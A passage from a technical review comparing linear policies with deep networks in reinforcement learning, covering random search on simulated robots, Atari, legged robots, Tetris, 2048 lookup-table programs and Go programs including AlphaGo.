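ARS needed the fewest episodes on four tasks. Its best average rewards across all settings and the three runs were 11,600 for the humanoid and 11,389 for the walker, higher than any Mania and colleagues had found in the literature.

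On the half-cheetah, however, ARS reached 5,024 after 10 million steps, while Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy method that trains a policy network alongside value networks, reached about 11,500. The best linear policy ARS found for the task scored only 6,722. Natural gradients had also stopped far below SAC's score, so the linear policy itself probably limited performance.

ARS had an advantage over its competitors because it trained on a modified reward. The standard hopper, walker, ant and humanoid tasks give a bonus for every step on which the robot has not fallen. The humanoid gets 5 points a step, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns it almost 5,000. ARS tended to find policies that did this, so Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training. They restored it for testing, which put the final scores on the same scale, but the networks had trained with the bonus, and some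 of them might also have improved without it.

Rajeswaran and colleagues had earlier counted a humanoid as successful at 5,280 points, but because of the bonus, it could earn almost as much by standing still. They did check by eye that policies with such scores could perform the task.

### The spread over a hundred runs

Because ARS needed little computation, Mania and colleagues could run it on each task with 100 random seeds. About 70% of the runs succeeded on most tasks, but only 20% did on the walker. At those rates, getting at least a 90% chance of one good policy takes two runs for most tasks and 11 for the walker.

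The walker's result in the three-run comparison was therefore misleading. If a fifth of runs succeed, three runs will all succeed less than 1% of the time. Mania and colleagues had chosen the settings that worked best on those same three seeds, which presumably explains much of the difference. They also criticize researchers across the field for reporting the data used in the final runs but not the data used to choose the settings.

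Some unsuccessful runs were merely slow, while others settled on a poor way of moving. ARS found policies that made the humanoid hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirling motion. The search was about as sensitive to its settings as to the random seed.

The paper's abstract says ARS uses "at least 15 times" less computing time than evolution strategies, while a later passage says up to 15 times less. ARS took a median of 12 to 17 hours of processor time, depending on the machine, to train a humanoid to 6,000 points, and evolution strategies took 197 to 240 hours. The ratio is between about 12 and 20, so 15 is a reasonable summary. With 48 processors, half the ARS runs finished within 21 minutes, but a quarter took more than 45 minutes.

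We can't credit the whole saving to the linear policy. ARS also needed fewer steps than evolution strategies (2 million against 31.6 million on the hopper, for example), and the two use different algorithms as well as different policies. They may also have run on different processors.

Another of the paper's tests evaluates the search separately from the policy. It uses the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. The best policy for this problem is exactly linear. Mania and colleagues chose a system with three state variables whose state grows by about 2.4% a step without control, or elevenfold over 100 steps.

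ARS found nearly optimal policies for this problem, but fitting a linear model and calculating the policy from it took orders of magnitude less data. Random search makes few assumptions about a problem, so it needs more data than a model-based method when a simple model is adequate.

### Linear policies that gradient methods missed

In *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks with Evolution Strategies and Linear Policy Networks*, Wong, de Nobel and colleagues (2024) compared search and gradient training more directly. They tested three evolution strategies that searched for linear policies against DQN, PPO and SAC, each trained both with its usual networks and with a single linear layer. Unlike ARS, the evolution strategies adapt how widely they sample during the search.

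In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the maximum score is 500. The linear policy has 8 weights, but only the difference between the totals for left and right matters, so four numbers determine what the agent does. The strategies found a perfect policy within their first few rounds, essentially by guessing. Linear DQN averaged 17 points and linear PPO averaged 197, while both deep versions reached 500.

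Linear DQN also picks the action with the larger weighted sum, so it could express the same policies. It failed because training adjusted its weights to fit values rather than to score well. The same difficulty may have affected DeepMind's linear layer on Atari.

For the MuJoCo robots, the next table gives the simplest of the three strategies, which adapts only one overall step size. Each score is the best in a run, averaged over five runs of equal length:

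| Task | Steps | Search, linear | PPO, deep | SAC, deep | PPO, linear | SAC, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.5 million | 281 | 62 | 50 | 33 | 30 |
| Hopper | 1 million | 2,594 | 2,938 | 3,620 | 910 | 138 |
| Half-cheetah | 3 million | 4,873 | 2,566 | 14,662 | 2,254 | 150 |
| Walker | 2 million | 1,924 | 4,003 | 3,790 | 490 | 766 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,647 | 2,904 | 6,372 | 4,467 | −28 |
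| Humanoid | 10 million | 821 | 2,490 | 7,282 | 3,561 | 652 |

On the first four tasks, the search found much better linear policies than PPO or SAC did. On the ant and humanoid, linear PPO beat both the search and deep PPO. Deep SAC had the highest score on four of the six tasks, and its score on the humanoid was almost nine times as high as the search's.

Given more time, the strategies did find good policies for the humanoid. In several trials they reached about 8,000 points, more than SAC's best. But the quickest run to reach 6,000 took 50 million steps, compared with 1 million for SAC. On the ant, the strategies needed 50 to 75 times as many steps as SAC to reach 5,000. Those steps take little compute and are easy to spread over many processors, so the search may still be attractive in a fast simulator, though far less so on a physical robot.

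Wong and colleagues suggest that gradient methods get caught in local optima when the policy is linear. That may be true of PPO and SAC with these settings, but not of gradient methods in general, because Rajeswaran and colleagues had found good linear policies for all six robots using a natural gradient. The settings for PPO and SAC came from earlier work with deep networks, whereas the strategies had separate settings for each task. A linear PPO with its own settings might have done considerably better.

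The swimmer is unusual because simple policies beat deep ones in all three studies. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, this may be because PPO and SAC discounted later rewards at γ = 0.99, while the evolution strategies maximised the episode's total reward.

### Atari games from memory

Wong and colleagues also trained linear policies on nine Atari games, with the console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead of the screen. The policy multiplies each byte by a separate weight for each action, so it has 768 weights in Space Invaders, which has six actions.

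Memory contents can suit a linear policy well. If one byte holds the player's horizontal position and another holds the opponent's, weights of +1 and −1 give the signed horizontal distance between them. The agents that worked from the screen needed millions of features for pairs of tiles to express such relations. Bellemare and colleagues' memory features split each byte into separate bits, which makes this subtraction less direct.

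The first column of scores is again for the simplest strategy, and the second gives the best result of any strategy in any trial. DQN's scores are DeepMind's from 2015:

| Game | Search on memory, average | Search on memory, best | DQN on pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 84,690 | 103,500 | 85,641 |
| Beam Rider | 2,215 | 5,072 | 6,846 |
| Boxing | 96 | 100 | 72 |
| Crazy Climber | 36,170 | 57,600 | 114,103 |
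| Enduro | 65 | 102 | 302 |
| Pong | 5.7 | 21 | 18.9 |
| Q*bert | 7,355 | 14,700 | 10,596 |
| Seaquest | 959 | 1,470 | 5,286 |
| Space Invaders | 1,640 | 2,635 | 1,976 |

On average, the search clearly beat DQN only in Boxing and roughly tied it in Atlantis. Its best policies beat DQN's average in five of the nine games. That comparison favors the search, because it sets the best of 15 trials against an average, but it does show that good linear policies exist in those games.

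Most of these comparisons change the input as well as the method. DQN had to find the objects on the screen, while the evolution strategies received the game's memory, which records its state. For Boxing and Space Invaders, Wong and colleagues also trained a deep DQN on the memory, and the evolution strategies still found better policies in fewer steps. When both methods used memory, linear DQN did worse than the evolution strategies in every game except Crazy Climber.

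Linear methods can score higher in Enduro and Pong than the search did. With Blob-PROST features, Sarsa(λ) had averaged 257 in Enduro and 20 in Pong, though after long training. In Space Invaders the search did better, scoring 1,640 against 723 for Blob-PROST. A linear agent's strengths therefore depend heavily on how the game is encoded. The games ran without sticky actions, so the policies faced less randomness than in the 2018 benchmark.

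### Linear controllers on real robots

Mania and colleagues warned that an algorithm might be exploiting a simulator's peculiarities, which can produce behavior that would fail on a physical robot. Several groups have since used linear policies on legged robots, partly because small onboard computers can run them easily.

In *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains*, Paigwar, Krishna and colleagues (2020) used ARS to train a policy for Stoch 2, a four-legged robot that costs less than $3,000. The policy's 11 inputs describe the slope of the ground and the body's last three orientations. Its 20 outputs shift, turn and stretch the half-ellipse along which each foot moves, and conventional software then calculates the joint angles.

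Training started from a hand-tuned policy on gentle slopes and moved to steeper ones, up to 11 degrees. It produced the best policy after 72 rounds, or about 32,000 simulated episodes. Paigwar and colleagues tested this policy only in simulation, where it handled pushes and changes in slope.

A similar method worked on Digit, a real two-legged robot that weighs 48 kilograms. Krishna, Castillo and colleagues (2022) trained linear policies for it in *Linear Policies are Sufficient to Realize Robust Bipedal Walking on Challenging Terrains*. The policy has 12 inputs and 5 outputs, so it could have 60 weights, but training adjusted only 13 and left the rest at zero.

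When Krishna and colleagues let ARS fill the whole table instead of fixing some entries at zero, it linked quantities that had no physical connection, such as the torso's forward tilt and a sideways shift of the foot. These links did little harm in simulation but made the policy fail on the robot. With the zeros in place, the policies transferred to the robot without further changes, and Digit walked on slopes, stairs and outdoor ground and withstood pushes.

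In *Force control for Robust Quadruped Locomotion*, Shirwatkar, Kurva and colleagues trained a linear policy with 504 weights for the four-legged robot Stoch3. The policy learned to imitate a controller that plans ahead with a model of the robot's physics. Training took under 30 minutes in simulation, and the real robot then walked outdoors using the policy. The researchers also tried a neural network and found it unnecessary. However, they note that earlier linear controllers had not matched the agility of planning methods, which have made four-legged robots jump and do backflips.

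In all three systems, engineers designed much of the controller by hand, including the basic path of each foot and the software that turns it into motor commands, and those parts are non-linear. On Atari, Blob-PROST did the difficult non-linear processing before the weighted sum, whereas these robots do much of it afterwards. The results show that a few well-chosen weights can keep a robot balanced if people have already decided how it should walk, but not that a linear map from sensors to motor torques would work.

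### Larger networks in control

Much of the control research of 2025 and 2026 is about making larger networks work, and researchers have moved on to harder tasks than running forwards. One is making a humanoid copy many different movements with a single policy. *SuperMimic* (2026) does this on a physical Unitree G1. It first trains a network to predict how the robot will move, and then trains the policy inside that model.

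Since the model is differentiable, the method can compute directly how each weight should change, whereas ARS has to estimate this from random trials. On a single graphics processor, the method outperformed a PPO system trained on a cluster, using less than a thousandth of the processor hours. Low training compute is therefore no longer always a reason to prefer a linear policy. Mania and colleagues had themselves called for more work on methods that learn a model.

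It is also difficult for a single simple policy to control several different humanoids. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), networks that used information about how the joints connect clearly outperformed an ordinary layered network, which receives the observation as one flat list. The ordinary network did worse even with extra information about the robot's body. A linear policy takes the same flat list and can't combine its entries non-linearly, so it would probably do even worse.

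Making a network larger helps less once it has the right structure. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) found that a medium-sized Transformer, the kind of network behind language models, performed at least as well as a much larger ordinary network. Enlarging the Transformer further brought only small gains, and only for some ways of controlling the robot.

Many of the gains from larger networks have come from enlarging the critic, the network that estimates values, rather than the policy. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two leading methods, BRO and SimbaV2, as relying on an enlarged critic. In *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026), a policy network of up to 106 million parameters brought no large improvement when the critic stayed the same size.

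This fits with the success of small linear policies. Representing the values of a complicated task may require a large network even when a fairly simple policy is good enough, as in the leaning robot example. Random search needs no critic. ARS often took fewer episodes than methods with one, although Wong and colleagues' strategies took far more steps than SAC on the ant and humanoid.

Small policies can cause problems in methods that use a critic, though. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) reports that shrinking SAC's policy network lowered its scores and also made the critics overfit. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), agents learned to reach goals without a designed reward. Enlarging the critic helped more than enlarging the policy in two of three tasks, including one with a humanoid, but enlarging the policy helped more when an ant had to cross a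 big maze.

The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) reports that networks of up to 1,024 layers improved results in goal-reaching tasks by factors of 2 to 50, although other studies found that too much depth can hurt. In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), critics with 3 million parameters worked on dog-running and humanoid-running tasks, but most designs did much worse with 33 or 139 million. Only combining a suitable architecture with a special training scheme prevented this.

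The case for deep networks is strongest when the robot works from camera images instead of joint angles. None of the linear robot policies above used a camera. *V-Simba* (2026) learns control from images with a network that limits the size of its features and weights, and it outperformed earlier visual methods on several benchmarks. Its results still varied a lot between runs on a few tasks, including one where a simulated hand uses a hammer, and the results of other visual methods varied by a similar amount.

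## Long records in single games: Tetris, 2048 and Go

People have worked on linear evaluation functions for Tetris, 2048 and Go for years, and have also tried neural networks. Most of these programs are given the rules, so they can compute the position after each legal move. They need only a value V(s) for each of those positions, whereas the Atari agents needed separate weights for every action.

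### Tetris

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time into a grid of 20 rows by 10 columns, and every full row disappears. Researchers usually award one point per cleared row, or line, and show the program the current piece but not the next one. The game has about 7 × 2^200 states.

As Algorta and Şimşek (2019) recount in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, the best program until 2008 was one that Pierre Dellacherie, by his own account an average player, had tuned by trial and error. It chooses the placement with the highest value of

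V = −4 × holes − cumulative wells − row transitions − column transitions − landing height + eroded cells

A hole is an empty square with a full one somewhere above it. A transition is a change between full and empty along a row or column. A well is a shaft of empty squares with full squares on both sides, and a well three squares deep counts as 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Landing height is how high the piece comes to rest, and eroded cells raise the score of a placement that clears rows containing many of the piece's own squares.

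A one-square hole with full squares all round it lowers the score by 8 points, the same as landing a piece eight rows higher. The hole itself accounts for 4 points, the row transitions it creates for 2 and the column transitions for 2. Counting holes means combining information from several squares, so the non-linearity is in the features, as it was in Blob-PROST.

| Year | Features | Tuning method | Average lines cleared |
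|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Holes and height of the tallest column | Approximate value iteration | 30, on 16 rows |
| 1996 | 21, including every column height | Policy iteration | 2,800, on 19 rows |
| 2002 | The same 21 | Natural policy gradient | 5,000 to 6,800 |
| 2003 | Dellacherie's six | By hand | 660,000 |
| 2009 | Dellacherie's six and two or three more | Cross-entropy search | 35 million |
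| 2013 | Dellacherie's six and three more | Classification-based policy iteration | 51 million |

Cross-entropy search draws many sets of weights at random, plays games with each and keeps the best sets. It then draws new sets using the mean and standard deviation of each weight among the best ones. If the three best sets have weights of −3, −4 and −5 on holes, the next round draws that weight with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of about 0.8. Extra noise, which shrinks over time, stops the search from narrowing too early. Like the random search for robot policies, this method uses only final scores, so V doesn't have to predict future reward.

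Classification-based policy iteration starts from a sample of positions. It tries each possible placement in every position and plays on for a while to estimate how good the placement is. An evolution strategy then searches for weights that select the good placements, penalizing worse mistakes more heavily. The sample came from games played by the 2009 controller, so the method needed a strong linear player to start with.

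The lead of 51 million lines over 35 million is uncertain. If the chance of losing is about the same at every piece, the standard deviation of a game's length is about equal to its mean, and an average over 100 games has a 95% interval of roughly ±20%. More games would narrow the interval, but 35 million lines take about 87 million pieces, and some researchers waited days for a single game to finish. Small changes in the rules also change scores greatly. Dellacherie's program played under a stricter rule for ending the game, so its score of 660,000 is an underestimate.

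No such problem could explain the rise from thousands of lines to millions. But the features and the tuning methods changed together, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from each.

With these features, the exact weights often matter little. According to Algorta and Şimşek, a piece has a median of 17 possible placements. Discarding every placement that is worse than another on some feature and better on none leaves a median of 3. A stronger test that also uses the features' order of importance leaves 1. *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a learner that works out separately whether more of each feature is good or bad. It needed at most 3,400 simulator calls per iteration, while classification-based policy iteration had a budget of 170,000 in the same paper.

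By the time of Algorta and Şimşek's survey, deep agents that learned Tetris from the raw grid had cleared at most a couple of hundred lines. *Bitboard version of Tetris AI* (2026) still uses a weighted sum of nine hand-designed features, on the grounds that 200 binary inputs are too many. That reason is weak, since DQN takes 28,224 pixels as input. A more likely difficulty is that an untrained player rarely completes a row, so it has little reward to learn from.

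The linear record also depends on counting one point per line. Many versions of the game give a large bonus for clearing four rows at once, which requires preparing a deep well and waiting for the right piece. Algorta and Şimşek doubt that a linear function is the best choice for those versions. They also judge that expert players without time pressure are still far better than any program.

### Lookup tables for 2048

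In 2048 the player slides all the tiles on a 4 by 4 board in one direction. When two equal tiles meet, they merge into one of twice the value, and the player scores the new tile's value. The game then adds a 2 (with 90% probability) or a 4 to an empty cell. A table of all positions would need about 10²⁰ entries.

The strongest linear programs use n-tuple networks, which are not neural networks but sets of smaller tables. Guei, Chen and Wu (2021) explain the method in *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048*. Each table covers a fixed group of cells, usually six, and has one entry for every combination of tiles in them. With 16 possible contents per cell, that makes 16⁶ or about 16.8 million entries. The value of a position is the sum of the matching entries:

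V(s) = LUT₁[φ₁(s)] + LUT₂[φ₂(s)] + … + LUT_m[φ_m(s)]

where φᵢ(s) is the pattern in the i-th group of cells and LUTᵢ is its lookup table. We can think of every entry as the weight on a binary feature that equals 1 when its pattern is on the board, so the method is linear. *Mastering 2048 with Delayed Temporal Coherence Learning, Multi-Stage Weight Promotion, Redundant Encoding* (2016) classes it as a variant of tile coding, an older way of building binary features.

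Learning uses TD(0). Suppose the current position's entries in two tables are 900 and 700, so its value V is 1,600. The next move earns 64 points and leads to a position worth 1,736, so the target is 1,800 and the error is 200. With a step size of 0.1, V should rise by 20, so each entry rises by 10.

Guei and colleagues used eight tables and read each one eight times, once for every rotation and reflection of the board. Evaluating a position therefore takes 64 lookups, even though the tables hold 134 million weights.

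A table can represent any interaction among its six cells, but summing several tables can't capture an interaction among cells that aren't all in one table. The program in *Multi-Stage Temporal Difference Learning for 2048-like Games* (2016) therefore has an additional feature for the number of large tiles anywhere on the board.

Tables also generalise poorly between tile values. Training on a pattern with a 16,384 tile doesn't update the entry for the same pattern with a 32,768 tile, and positions with very large tiles are rare in training. Guei and colleagues worked around this by halving the largest tiles before evaluating some late positions. Their average score rose from 586,583 to 625,377, but the difference is within the margin of error.

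One of their experiments showed that ordinary training had missed better play that the tables could represent. They compared eight tables whose entries started at zero with eight otherwise identical tables whose entries started at 40,000 each. High starting values make unfamiliar positions look attractive, so the program explores them without random moves. After 100 million games, the average score was 309,208 with the zero start and 361,471 with the high start. The program reached a 32,768 tile in none of its test games with the zero start and in about 22% with the high start.

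The best programs add expectimax search, which looks several moves ahead, averages over the possible new tiles and assumes the program always chooses its best move. At 1-ply, the program only compares the positions its possible moves lead to.

| Program | Weights | 1-ply | 3-ply | 5-ply | Longest search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaśkowski's, from the 2016 paper | 1,342 million | 324,710 | 511,759 | 545,833 | 609,104, at 1 second per move |
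| Guei and colleagues' | 268 million | 412,785 | 563,316 | 608,679 | 625,377, at 6-ply |

Both programs use separate sets of tables for different phases of the game. The two best scores come from only 100 games each, with uncertainties of about ±40,000, so they don't show which program is stronger. Playing more games at 6-ply would take a long time, because Guei and colleagues' program made 2.5 moves a second at that depth on one processor thread. Each new tile adds 2.2 to the board on average, so reaching a 32,768 tile takes about 15,000 moves, or more than an hour and a half. Training on 200 million games took 66 hours on one processor.

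Search partly makes up for a weaker evaluation. At 1-ply, Guei and colleagues' eight tables scored 32% more than a set of four, but at 5-ply they scored only 12% more. The four tables scored 417,712 with 3-ply search, while the eight tables scored 370,194 without it.

### Deep agents in 2048

Standard deep agents have scored far lower. In *2048* (2025), DQN averaged 1,443 points and PPO 1,831 after 5,000 games, and the best agent, H-DQN, averaged 6,536 after 9,000. An early n-tuple program averaged 99,916 in 2014 after training on a million games. It had at least a hundred times as much training as the deep agents, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a network could eventually learn.

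DeepMind's Stochastic MuZero is a more serious competitor. Its networks learn a model of the game, including the random new tiles, and the program searches ahead with that model. Antonoglou (2022) reports in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* that it matched or exceeded the best earlier results in a set of games that included 2048. Any comparison with the table-based programs depends on how deeply they are allowed to search, because Guei and colleagues' average score rises by about half between 1-ply and 6-ply search.

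Stochastic MuZero's search has no fixed depth to compare with that of the n-tuple programs, because its tree grows deeper along promising moves. Each step of the search also requires a pass through a network, which takes far more computation than 64 lookups. But Stochastic MuZero had to learn how the game works, whereas the n-tuple programs received the exact rules. Its result is therefore more impressive for general game-playing, whichever program scores higher in 2048. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) still lists 625,377 and 609,104 at the top of its reference scores.

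### Local patterns in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory. They can capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Reinforcement Learning of Local Shape in the Game of Go* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2007) applied linear function approximation to the small 9 by 9 board, using over a million features for small patterns of stones.

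The same researchers used simpler features in *Temporal-difference search in computer Go* (2012), one for each arrangement of black, white and empty points in each square of up to 3 by 3 points. A 3 by 3 square has 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements and fits on the board in 49 places, which gives 964,467 features. Smaller squares bring the total to 969,894, of which at most 388 are active at once. A fixed curve converts the weighted sum into a probability of winning. Their program, RLGO, could evaluate about 500,000 positions a second on a 2 GHz processor.

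On the Elo rating scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. After a million training games against itself, RLGO had a rating of about 1,200 in the researchers' own tournaments. A version that used only 2-by-2 board patterns stopped improving after about 2,000 games, at a rating of about 1,000. A version with 3-by-3 patterns overtook it only after about 100,000 games, because each pattern came up much less often.

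In 2007 Silver and colleagues had already identified the program's local view as its main weakness. It would add stones to a group that could not survive. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, and this can depend on stones far outside any 3 by 3 square. The features give a corner pattern the same value in every game, although it may be alive in one and dead in another.

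Looking further ahead helped only moderately. On a public server for Go programs, RLGO's rating was 1,050 when it looked one move ahead and 1,350 when it looked five ahead.

Retraining during the game worked much better. Before each move, the newer version of RLGO played thousands of games against itself from the current position and updated its weights as it went. The weights then had to suit only the positions likely to arise soon, rather than every position. In the researchers' tournaments, the rating with single-point features, which record only where the stones are, rose from about 200 to 1,200. The weights went out of date quickly, and using those from six moves earlier lowered the full program's rating from 1,700 to 1,200.

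On the server, retraining and search together raised RLGO's rating to 2,130. That was above the roughly 1,850 of the best earlier programs with learned neural networks, but below the 2,600 of the strongest programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating many games. RLGO also relied on another program's hand-written policy, which chose the moves in its simulated games after the first six. Retraining of this kind is practical only if evaluating a position takes very little computation, because the program has to update its weights thousands of times during a timed game.

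### AlphaGo's fast and slow policies

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional Go player on the full 19 by 19 board without a handicap. It used a linear policy as well as deep networks. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures for both.

The linear rollout policy computes a weighted sum of features for each legal move and converts the sums into probabilities. Most of the features are patterns in the 3 by 3 square around the candidate move and in a 12-point diamond around the opponent's last move. The policy network has 13 layers and takes the whole board as input. Both learned to predict the moves of strong human players. The rollout policy was right 24.2% of the time and took 2 microseconds to choose a move. The main text gives 57.0% and 3 milliseconds for the network, so the network was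 more than twice as accurate but took 1,500 times as long.

However, a more detailed table in the same paper shows that those two figures for the network belong to different versions:

| Policy | Correct predictions | Time per position | Wins without search | Wins inside AlphaGo's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rollout policy | 24.2% | 0.002 ms | – | – |
| Network with 128 filters | 54.6% | 2.8 ms | 36% | 53% |
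| Network with 192 filters, the match version | 55.4% | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| Network with 256 filters, averaged over 8 orientations | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

The last two columns give wins against the match version. The network that reached 57.0% took 55.3 milliseconds. That is about 28,000 times as long as the rollout policy took, compared with 2,400 times for the match network. The most accurate network won 69% of its games when the programs played without search, but only 5% with search, because it was too slow to examine enough positions.

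AlphaGo uses the two kinds of policy for different jobs. Each simulation follows the most promising moves to the edge of the search tree. When a new position is added to the tree, the policy network evaluates it once and assigns a probability to every move. The search uses these probabilities to choose which moves to try first. They need to be accurate because they guide every later visit to that position.

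The rollout policy then plays the rest of the game for both sides to see who wins. If 200 moves remain, this takes about 0.4 milliseconds. The match network would need about a second to play the same moves, so one search thread could finish only about five games in the 5 seconds allowed per move. The rollout policy's errors matter less because the program averages over many games and the same policy plays both sides.

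A separate value network estimates the winner directly from the position. AlphaGo averages this estimate with the rollout result. Silver and colleagues measured what each part was worth:

| Policy network | Value network | Linear rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
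| Yes, without search | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

In versions without the policy network, a second linear policy with more features guided the search. The version in the last row therefore had no neural network, and adding both networks improved it by 1,433 points. But the rollouts added 713 points to a program that already had both networks, so the linear rollout policy was still very useful at that time.

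The rating of 1,457 understates how well a program without deep networks could play. Crazy Stone, the strongest commercial program in the tournament, had a rating of 1,929, and AlphaGo's rollout policy contained less hand-written Go knowledge than such programs did. The networks also had a hardware advantage. Every version had 5 seconds per move and 48 processors, but those that combined networks with search also had eight graphics processors.

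AlphaGo's networks also took hand-designed features as input, such as the number of empty points next to each group. A network of the size used in matches, given only the stones, predicted 47.6% of moves, compared with 55.4% with the features, and won 15% of games when used in the search. Later DeepMind programs dropped both these features and the rollouts. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that one of them, MuZero, plays at a superhuman level without access to the rules during its search.

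### Why linear methods lasted longer in some games

In 2048, one table covers six of the 16 cells. In Go, a 3 by 3 square covers 11% of the 9 by 9 board and 2.5% of the 19 by 19 board. Larger patterns soon have too many arrangements to list, about 850 billion for a 5 by 5 square. Tetris doesn't need these tables, because a few counts over the whole grid contain most of the information a player needs to rank placements.

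Speed helped linear methods in all three games, but it helped most where a rough evaluation was already nearly right. In 2048, searching a few moves ahead corrected many of the errors. In Tetris, a program with a linear evaluation function that used the next piece as well as the current one cleared 480 million lines in 2005, although its rules and features differed from those of later programs that used only the current piece. In Go, whether a group survives may depend on moves too far ahead for a short search to find, and linear programs needed retraining or many simulated games to compensate.

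These explanations fit the records, but no experiment here tests each one separately. The programs differed in features, training, search and hardware at once. A deep Tetris agent that had received as much development as the linear controllers might also have done much better.

Researchers also rarely count the human effort that went into the features. The 66 hours of training for 2048 leave out the years in which several groups searched for good sets of cells, and AlphaGo's training time leaves out the design of its inputs. Some of this work no longer requires people. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, AI coding agents wrote complete 2048 programs, including the evaluation and the search, limited to one second of processor time per game. In two of the paper's test conditions, the average score was between those of two smaller n-tuple networks, 99,916 and 174,000.

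## What linear baselines show about playing many games

The best linear programs for Tetris, 2048 and Go each played a single game, using features people had chosen for that game. Researchers in general game-playing want one design that does well at many games. They use the term "general game-playing" for several tasks, and an agent can be good at one of them and useless at another.

On Atari, researchers usually run one method with the same settings on every game, but train a new agent from scratch each time. Only the program, its settings and any fixed features carry over between games. Deep methods have often needed new settings when researchers moved them to another kind of problem. Fujimoto and colleagues compare Rainbow, a common choice for Atari, with TD3, a common choice for simulated robots. TD3's learning rate is 16 times Rainbow's, its batches are three times as large, and it starts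 with 1,000 random steps instead of 20,000. They developed MR.Q to try to avoid such changes.

It is harder to train one agent, with a single set of weights, to play many games. Fujimoto and colleagues cite Gato, a 2022 network that handled many tasks but learned them by imitating a large collection of expert behaviour. In 2018, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reported that attempts to transfer skills between Atari games had been limited to about a dozen games, most of them similar. These attempts generally started from networks already expert at individual games.

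In a third version of the task, a program receives the rules of a new game and has to play it. Soemers, Piette and colleagues explain in *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) that agents in the International General Game Playing competition see the rules only when the contest starts, so they have little time to train. Atari agents never see the rules, but they may practise a game for weeks of playing time.

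### What the linear agents had learned to do

Defazio and Graepel recorded their linear agents' scores and also watched videos of them playing. In most of the games they examined, the agent held down the fire button and repeated a very simple sequence of movements. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, Sarsa usually alternated between down-left and down-right while firing. In Krull, the agent jumped repeatedly and earned a very high score. In Gopher, the actor-critic agent moved to a fixed point to the right of its starting position and kept firing, which apparently worked because the enemy's behavior was simple.

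A weighted sum of tile colours can easily produce such behaviour with very little information about the fish. If down-right has the higher value when the submarine is in one tile, and down-left when it is in the next, the agent will move back and forth between the two.

The agents' objectives also affected how they played. The ETTR agent, which was designed only to reach the next reward quickly, kept its submarine near the surface, where there was more to shoot. The bottom of the screen is safer, but staying near the surface did not noticeably lower the agent's scores. The ETTR agent also beat the other algorithms in Gopher, Q*bert and Road Runner, where the player mostly has to react to what is in the neighbouring squares.

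A high score may mean only that a game has an easy source of points. Machado and colleagues warn that an agent can get stuck in a loop of small rewards and ignore what people would consider the aim of the game. In Krull, Blob-PROST's median trial scored three times as much as a human player, and repeated jumping may explain part of that result.

Short repeated movements did not help in Zaxxon, where the player has to leave the left side of the screen within about ten seconds or die without scoring. If Sarsa's weights start at zero and every reward is zero, every error δ is also zero, so the agent learns nothing until it happens to survive and score. After that, dying lowers its estimates, but the decision that caused the death came much earlier. With λ = 0.9 and Defazio and Graepel's discount rate, a decision made five seconds earlier receives only about 0.1% of the full correction.

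With every algorithm, some runs never learned to move to the centre, and others learned to do so but later lost the behaviour. The runs that lost it show that a weighted sum of the features could express it. In those runs the difficulty was in learning, so a more expressive value function would not necessarily have helped.

### Playing from memory

An agent can even score well without looking at the screen. The Brute, which Machado and colleagues describe, stores the games it has played as a tree. Each node represents one complete history of actions and observations, and the program works backwards from the ends of the branches to find which action leads to the highest score. It follows the best path it has found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. It doesn't generalise, so it treats two nearly identical screens with different histories as unrelated.

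Without randomness, one attempt at a sequence of actions is enough to learn exactly what it is worth. Machado and colleagues trained the Brute on five games for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions:

| Game | The Brute, no randomness | Linear, no randomness | DQN, no randomness | The Brute, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 4,173 | 3,501 | 308 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 2,098 | 4,687 | 428 |
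| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 0.0 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,340 | 1,397 | 81 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 723 | 673 | 148 |

The Brute beat both learning agents in Asterix and Space Invaders and lost to both in the other three games. In an earlier test under different rules, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Those scores reflect the design of the test more than the Brute's ability to play. In a game without randomness, a score measures how good a sequence of actions the program has found, and the program may be unable to play from positions outside that sequence. With sticky actions, a memorised sequence with 20 changes of action has only a 0.3% chance of running without a delay.

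Neural networks can memorise too. Machado and colleagues reproduce 2015 results from Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone, who tested networks that an evolutionary method had trained on 61 Atari games. The networks trained without randomness did much worse when the games included a little randomness. Those trained with random disturbances scored lower in the unchanged games but handled randomness better.

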